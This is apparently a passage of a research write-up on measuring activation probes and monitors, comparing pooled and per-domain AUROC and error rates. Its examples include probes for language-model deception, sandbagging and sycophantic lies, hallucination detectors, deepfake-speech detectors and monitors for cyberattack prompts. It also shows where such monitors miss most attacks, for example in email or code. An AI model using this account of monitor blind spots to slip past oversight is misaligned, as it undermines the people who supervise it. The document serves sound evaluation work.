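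The worst transfers were from role-play to sandbagging, with AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273 in all five models, so those probes usually ranked deceptive answers below honest ones. The difference in format may partly explain this, since the role-play responses are free text and the sandbagging responses are answers to multiple-choice questions. Within the sandbagging dataset, even the probe on the 1-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of at least 0.99, which suggests that some surface clue reveals the label. The other 25 transfers had an average AUROC of only 0.52, so the reversed results don't account for all of the failure.

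Results on one model can depend heavily on the kind of deception. Ying and colleagues also used Llama-3.3-70B and found that earlier probes, including one that followed Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' design, failed on sycophantic lies and on the dataset in which true statements count as lies. The AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 are evidence that the simple training data and several realistic scenarios share a signal, but they do not establish that every lie contains it.

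The failures in the smaller models are equally limited evidence. Training a probe on one of these datasets did not produce a direction that works on the others, but training on several together still might. Three datasets may be too few to test this, since holding one out leaves only two for training. In the earlier calculation, adding a second training dataset raises the AUROC on a new dataset only from 0.59 to 0.62, even though a probe that used just the shared direction would reach 0.76.

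## When the pooled score is the right one

A probe can do well in every cell of a transfer matrix even if its scores run much higher on some datasets than on others. That difference can matter a great deal in a deployed monitor. The argument for a pooled score has four steps:

1. A deployed monitor receives a mixture of text from many domains.
2. It applies the same threshold to all of it.
3. A single threshold works well only if scores are comparable across domains, so that a harmful example from one domain scores above a harmless example from another.
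4. Per-domain AUROC never compares examples from different domains, so it cannot show whether their scores are comparable.

A pooled AUROC includes these comparisons, and on this argument it is closer to the monitor's actual job.

### One threshold for every domain

Researchers who detect faked speech have made this case. They usually report the equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where a detector rejects the same share of genuine recordings as it accepts of fakes. *AUDDT* (2025), which presents a toolkit for testing these detectors, points out that calculating the EER separately for each dataset gives each one its own ideal threshold, whereas a deployed detector needs one threshold chosen in advance. Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Speech DF Arena*, therefore also combine the scores from 14 datasets and calculate a pooled EER with one global threshold.

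Using a single threshold across all datasets changes the ranking of the detectors. XLSR-Mamba has the second-lowest average EER of the 12 open-source systems, at 14.2%, behind XLSR+SLS at 13.8%. With a single threshold, its EER rises to 20.1% and it drops to fifth place, while XLSR+SLS rises only to 15.7%. Pooling can also lower a detector's EER. Wav2Vec2 ECAPA has an average EER of 38.6% but a pooled EER of 28.8%, perhaps because large datasets count for more in the pooled figure, or because its scores are higher on datasets with more genuine speech.

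Zhou and Wang (2026), in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, show how much a per-dataset score can leave out. Their detector had an EER of 0.21% on new recordings from the benchmark it was trained on, and 11.2% on In-the-Wild, a collection of real and faked recordings of public figures. But when they kept the threshold from the original benchmark, the detector rejected 78.7% of the genuine speech in In-the-Wild and accepted 0.3% of the fakes. The genuine recordings still mostly scored above the fakes, but most of the genuine ones scored below the threshold.

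Zhou and Wang prove that the EER, like AUROC, depends only on the order of the scores. Adding 10 to every score in one dataset would therefore leave all the per-dataset results unchanged, so the fourth step of the argument is correct.

### Perfect in every domain, poor when pooled

Score offsets between domains can make a pooled AUROC much lower than every per-domain AUROC. Suppose there are K domains of equal size, each with half its examples positive. A probe separates the classes perfectly within each domain, but all its scores in each domain are higher than those in the one before. Movahhedrad and colleagues use the score 4g + y, where g is the domain number and y is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one. Negatives and positives then score 4 and 5 in the first domain, and 8 and 9 in the second.

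Within-domain pairs make up 1/K of all pairs, and the probe ranks all of them correctly. For any two different domains, a positive from the higher-scoring domain always beats a negative from the lower-scoring one, which is correct. A positive from the lower-scoring domain always loses to a negative from the higher-scoring one, which is wrong. These two kinds of pair are equally common, so the cross-domain AUROC is 1/2. Splitting the pooled score into its two parts gives

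pooled AUROC = (1/K) × 1 + (1 − 1/K) × 1/2 = 1/2 + 1/(2K)

This is 0.75 for two domains and 0.55 for ten, although every per-domain AUROC is 1.0.

Whether the pooled AUROC of 0.55 understates the probe depends on how the monitor sets its thresholds. If it has a single threshold, placed between the negatives and positives of one domain, it classifies that domain perfectly. It flags everything in the higher-scoring domains and passes everything in the lower-scoring ones, so it gets half of the examples in each of those domains right. Its overall accuracy is then 1/2 + 1/(2K), the same as the pooled AUROC, which therefore describes its performance fairly. But if the monitor can tell which domain a text comes from, it can use a separate threshold for each domain and make no mistakes.

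Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, found a milder version of this in real activations. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct read correct and incorrect answers to questions about multiplication, the dates of historical events, and how often a word appears in a list. One of their measures, the attention score, reflects how strongly each token attends to itself rather than to earlier tokens. For the largest errors, its AUROC was 0.86 on multiplication, 0.75 on history and 0.65 on counting, but 0.60 on all three combined. Some of the drop may come from the choice of layer, because each figure is for the best layer, and multiplication had a different best layer from the other two.

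### Benchmark mixes and real traffic

The decisive objection to pooled AUROC is that it describes the mix of domains in the test set, which need not resemble the mix that a monitor will receive. In the example with offset scores, if the domains hold shares q₁, q₂, …, q_K of the examples, Movahhedrad and colleagues show that the pooled AUROC is

1/2 + (q₁² + q₂² + … + q_K²)/2

The pooled score is 0.75 when the two domains are equal in size and 0.91 when the split is 90% to 10%, although the probe's scores within each domain are the same in both cases.

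The base rates may not match real use either. In *HalluScan* (2026), the tested models hallucinated on 93% of questions from TruthfulQA and 74% from Natural Questions, but rarely on ARC-Challenge. A chatbot's users will not ask these kinds of questions in the same proportions. Researchers still pool datasets this way, as in *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), which compares hallucination detectors by their AUROC over all its datasets combined.

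A pooled AUROC also doesn't measure by itself how comparable scores are across domains. Offsets lower it in the example above, but raise it when the higher-scoring domains also have higher base rates. *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) describes this problem with pinned AUC, a metric for toxic-comment classifiers. The metric is computed on a mix of comments about one group and comments from a general background. The classifier scored the group's comments too high by the same amount in three test sets, but the measured bias varied with the share of toxic comments in the background.

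Researchers can instead examine the offset directly. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) recommends three AUROCs for each group. The first is computed within the group and is low when the classifier separates the group's classes poorly. The second compares the group's negatives with the background's positives and is low when the group's scores run too high. The third compares the group's positives with the background's negatives and is low when the group's scores run too low.

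The objection about the mix no longer applies if the developer draws the test set at random from the monitor's own traffic and labels it. Pooled AUROC is then a sensible measure for a monitor that ranks all conversations so that human reviewers can read the most suspicious ones first. If attacks are more common through one product than another, scoring that product's conversations higher is useful, and per-domain AUROC doesn't measure that benefit. The developer should still compare the result with an identity-only baseline to see how much the probe adds, and repeat the test when the traffic changes.

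### Rankings that change with the mix

Ghinassi, La and Ong (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings*, chose not to use pooled AUROC as their main result. They tested ways to predict whether a model's answers were correct on UNO-Bench, a benchmark of 3,730 questions about images, audio and video. Accuracy across its four parts ranged from about 40% on open-ended questions to over 80% on visual ones, so a pooled AUROC would reward a method just for being more confident on the easier parts.

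Their results for answers by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite include an example. Semantic Volume measures how much six sampled answers differ from one another, and average grounding measures how closely the model's reasoning matches the images and audio:

| Method | Pooled AUROC | Average of the four parts |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic Volume | 0.637 | 0.602 |
| Average grounding | 0.612 | 0.610 |

These differences are small. The 95% interval for the pooled score of average grounding runs from 0.587 to 0.629, so it is uncertain which of the two methods scores higher on either measure.

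Ghinassi and colleagues still use pooled figures for some comparisons of two methods on the same questions. They argue that differences between the parts affect both methods and largely cancel. But this doesn't always happen, even in their own table, where replacing the pooled score with the average lowers the score for Semantic Volume by 0.035 and the score for average grounding by only 0.002.

Movahhedrad and colleagues tested how much such a ranking can change. They took 11,019 answers by the language model Stable LM 2 12B to exam questions, questions about a passage, school mathematics and trivia. Every answer had a score from each of 35 uncertainty methods, which gives 595 pairs of methods. They used half of the data to decide which method in each pair was better overall, and tested the comparisons on the other half. In 239 pairs, the better method did better within each of the four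 tasks. But for 66 of those 239 pairs, some mix of the four tasks gave the other method a higher pooled AUROC.

Aligning the scores removed all 66 reversals. For each method and task, Movahhedrad and colleagues replaced a score with its rank among that method's scores on that task, using the first half of the data as the reference. Each method's scores then had nearly the same distribution in every task. When the distributions match exactly, the gap between two methods' pooled AUROCs is

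pooled gap = [q₁π₁(1 − π₁) × gap₁ + … + q_K π_K(1 − π_K) × gap_K] / [π(1 − π)]

Here q_k is the share of examples from task k, π_k is that task's base rate, gap_k is the difference between the two methods' AUROCs on that task, and π is the overall base rate. No weight is negative, so a method that is ahead in every task stays ahead whatever the mix of tasks. When each method was better at some tasks, the winner still depended on the mix after alignment. This was true of 347 of the 595 pairs, compared with 422 before alignment.

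Movahhedrad and colleagues searched for the worst mix, so the 66 reversals don't show how often a reversal would usually happen, only that it can. For one pair they examined closely, starting from equal shares, about 13% of the examples had to move from some tasks to others before the losing method could lead by 0.01, and about 17% in the second half of the data. The reversals also depended on how strictly the answers were marked. Of the 62 found in the first half, only 13 held in the second half under all three definitions of a correct answer. In a separate test on distorted photographs, one method won within all four families of distortion in 15 of 18 comparisons, and no mix reversed any of those 15.

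### What alignment needs and what it discards

Aligning scores by domain requires the monitor to identify the domain of each new text and to have reference scores from that domain. A company may know which of its products a request came through, but it will have no reference scores for an unfamiliar kind of document.

Alignment also removes real differences in risk. A perfect truth detector has a pooled AUROC of 1.0 on the two datasets from the 0.90 example, where 90% of the statements in A and 10% of those in B are true. Replacing each score with its rank within its dataset gives A and B the same distribution of scores, even though A contains far more true statements. The true statements in A then fill the top 90% of ranks and the false statements in B fill the bottom 90%, so most of the two ranges overlap. A true statement from A outranks a false one from B only 60% of the time, and the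 pooled AUROC falls to 0.68.

Zhou and Wang found that this dependence on base rates causes problems in practice. One correction they tested treats the highest-scoring quarter of the new recordings as genuine and the lowest-scoring quarter as fake, then places the threshold between the two. On In-the-Wild, where 63% of the recordings are genuine, it reduced the average of the two error rates from 39.5% to 24.4%. In their sample from another benchmark, 96% of the recordings were fakes, so both quarters were mostly fakes. The detector then accepted every recording, which raised the average error from 17.1% to 50%.

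A reference set that contains only known negatives avoids this problem, because its scores don't depend on how common positives are. Movahhedrad and colleagues also tried this kind of alignment, and it removed all but one of the 66 reversals. The method requires labeled negatives, which may be easy to get for ordinary customer requests but harder for true and false statements.

Yeats and colleagues use a different kind of normalisation that needs no reference data from the domain. It compares each response with altered copies of itself:

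1. Find the number that the response gives as its answer.
2. Make six copies, changing the number by −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5.
3. Have the model read the original and all the copies, and calculate the detection measure for each.
4. Subtract the average of the copies from the value for the original, and divide by the standard deviation of the copies.

For the smallest errors, this raised the attention score's AUROC on the three kinds of question combined from 0.55 to 0.89. For two measures of how spread out the activations are, the AUROC rose from about 0.56 to 0.96.

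Removing offsets between domains cannot explain all of this gain. Before normalisation, one of the two measures that reached 0.96 had an average AUROC of only 0.68 within the three domains. If the domains are equal in size and have the same share of errors, a third of all pairs are within-domain, so a pooled AUROC of 0.96 requires a within-domain AUROC of at least 0.88. Comparing answers with other possible answers must therefore have improved the ranking within domains too. When a wrong answer is off by exactly one of the six amounts, one of the copies contains the correct answer.

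This method also has drawbacks. The model has to read seven responses instead of one, and someone has to decide what counts as a suitable alteration, which is much easier for a number than for a paragraph of advice. Because all seven responses answer the same question, the normalised score loses most of the information about how risky that question is.

### Error rates at the shared threshold

The developer of a monitor with one threshold should report its detection rate and false alarm rate in each domain. AUROC, pooled or not, summarises all possible thresholds, including many that nobody would use. The developer should choose the threshold on separate data and keep it fixed for the test.

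Kramár and colleagues report their probes for detecting cyberattacks in this way. They choose one threshold by minimising a weighted sum of error rates on validation data, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. They trained the two probes below on short prompts. The second differs mainly in using only the strongest response among the tokens instead of a weighted average:

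| Probe | Short ordinary prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long ordinary prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, average | 0.3% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| Attention, strongest response | 1.9% | 8.4% | 44.0% | 0.0% |

The probes perform similarly on short prompts but fail in opposite ways on long ones. This suggests that the first probe's scores fall on long prompts and the second's rise. Per-domain AUROCs would show whether either probe still ranks long attacks above long ordinary prompts. If one does, a different threshold for long prompts could fix its errors there.

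An invented example shows how the two kinds of figure work together. Suppose a monitor receives 100,000 harmless requests and 100 attacks a day from four sources. Scores are normally distributed with the same spread everywhere, but they run low on email and high on tool use:

| Source (invented) | Harmless requests | Attacks | AUROC | Attacks caught | False alarm rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
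| Chat | 70,000 | 40 | 0.96 | 69% | 2.3% | 1,592 |
| Email | 15,000 | 20 | 0.96 | 16% | 0.02% | 3 |
| Tool use | 5,000 | 20 | 0.96 | 98% | 31% | 1,543 |
| Code | 10,000 | 20 | 0.64 | 7% | 2.3% | 228 |

The pooled AUROC is 0.87, and overall the monitor catches 52% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 3.4%. These figures don't show that tool use makes up 5% of the traffic but 46% of the false alarms, or that the monitor misses most attacks by email.

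The monitor misses most attacks in both email and code. In email, it ranks attacks well, but the threshold is too high. In code, it ranks them poorly, so no threshold will work well and improving detection would require a better probe. If the developer lowers the threshold for email and raises it for tool use until both have a false alarm rate of 2.3%, the monitor catches about 57 attacks a day instead of 52, and false alarms fall from about 3,370 a day to 2,280.

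Per-domain rates are also useful when a benchmark's mix of domains differs from the mix someone expects. They can estimate the overall detection rate by multiplying each domain's detection rate by its expected share of the attacks and adding the results. The same method gives the overall false alarm rate, using each domain's share of the harmless requests. Both estimates assume that the requests within each domain stay similar. Recalculating a pooled AUROC for a new mix also requires the AUROC for each domain's attacks against each domain's harmless requests.

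The rates can also help a developer decide what data to collect. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) tests probes that flag conversations with serious consequences, which average an AUROC of about 0.92 across the test datasets. But the probes often raised false alarms on very short remarks in a mental health dataset, and missed many cases in a tool-use dataset where the stakes depended on context. Adding as few as 256 examples from the intended use to the training data improved performance significantly.

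Estimating the rates takes many examples from each domain. In the invented table, the detection rate for email comes from 20 attacks a day, so a single day's figure could easily be 5% or 30%. Low false alarm rates are particularly hard to confirm. If a monitor flags none of 3,000 harmless requests from a domain, the 95% upper limit on its false alarm rate there is still about 0.1%. On 70,000 chat requests a day, that would mean up to 70 false alarms.
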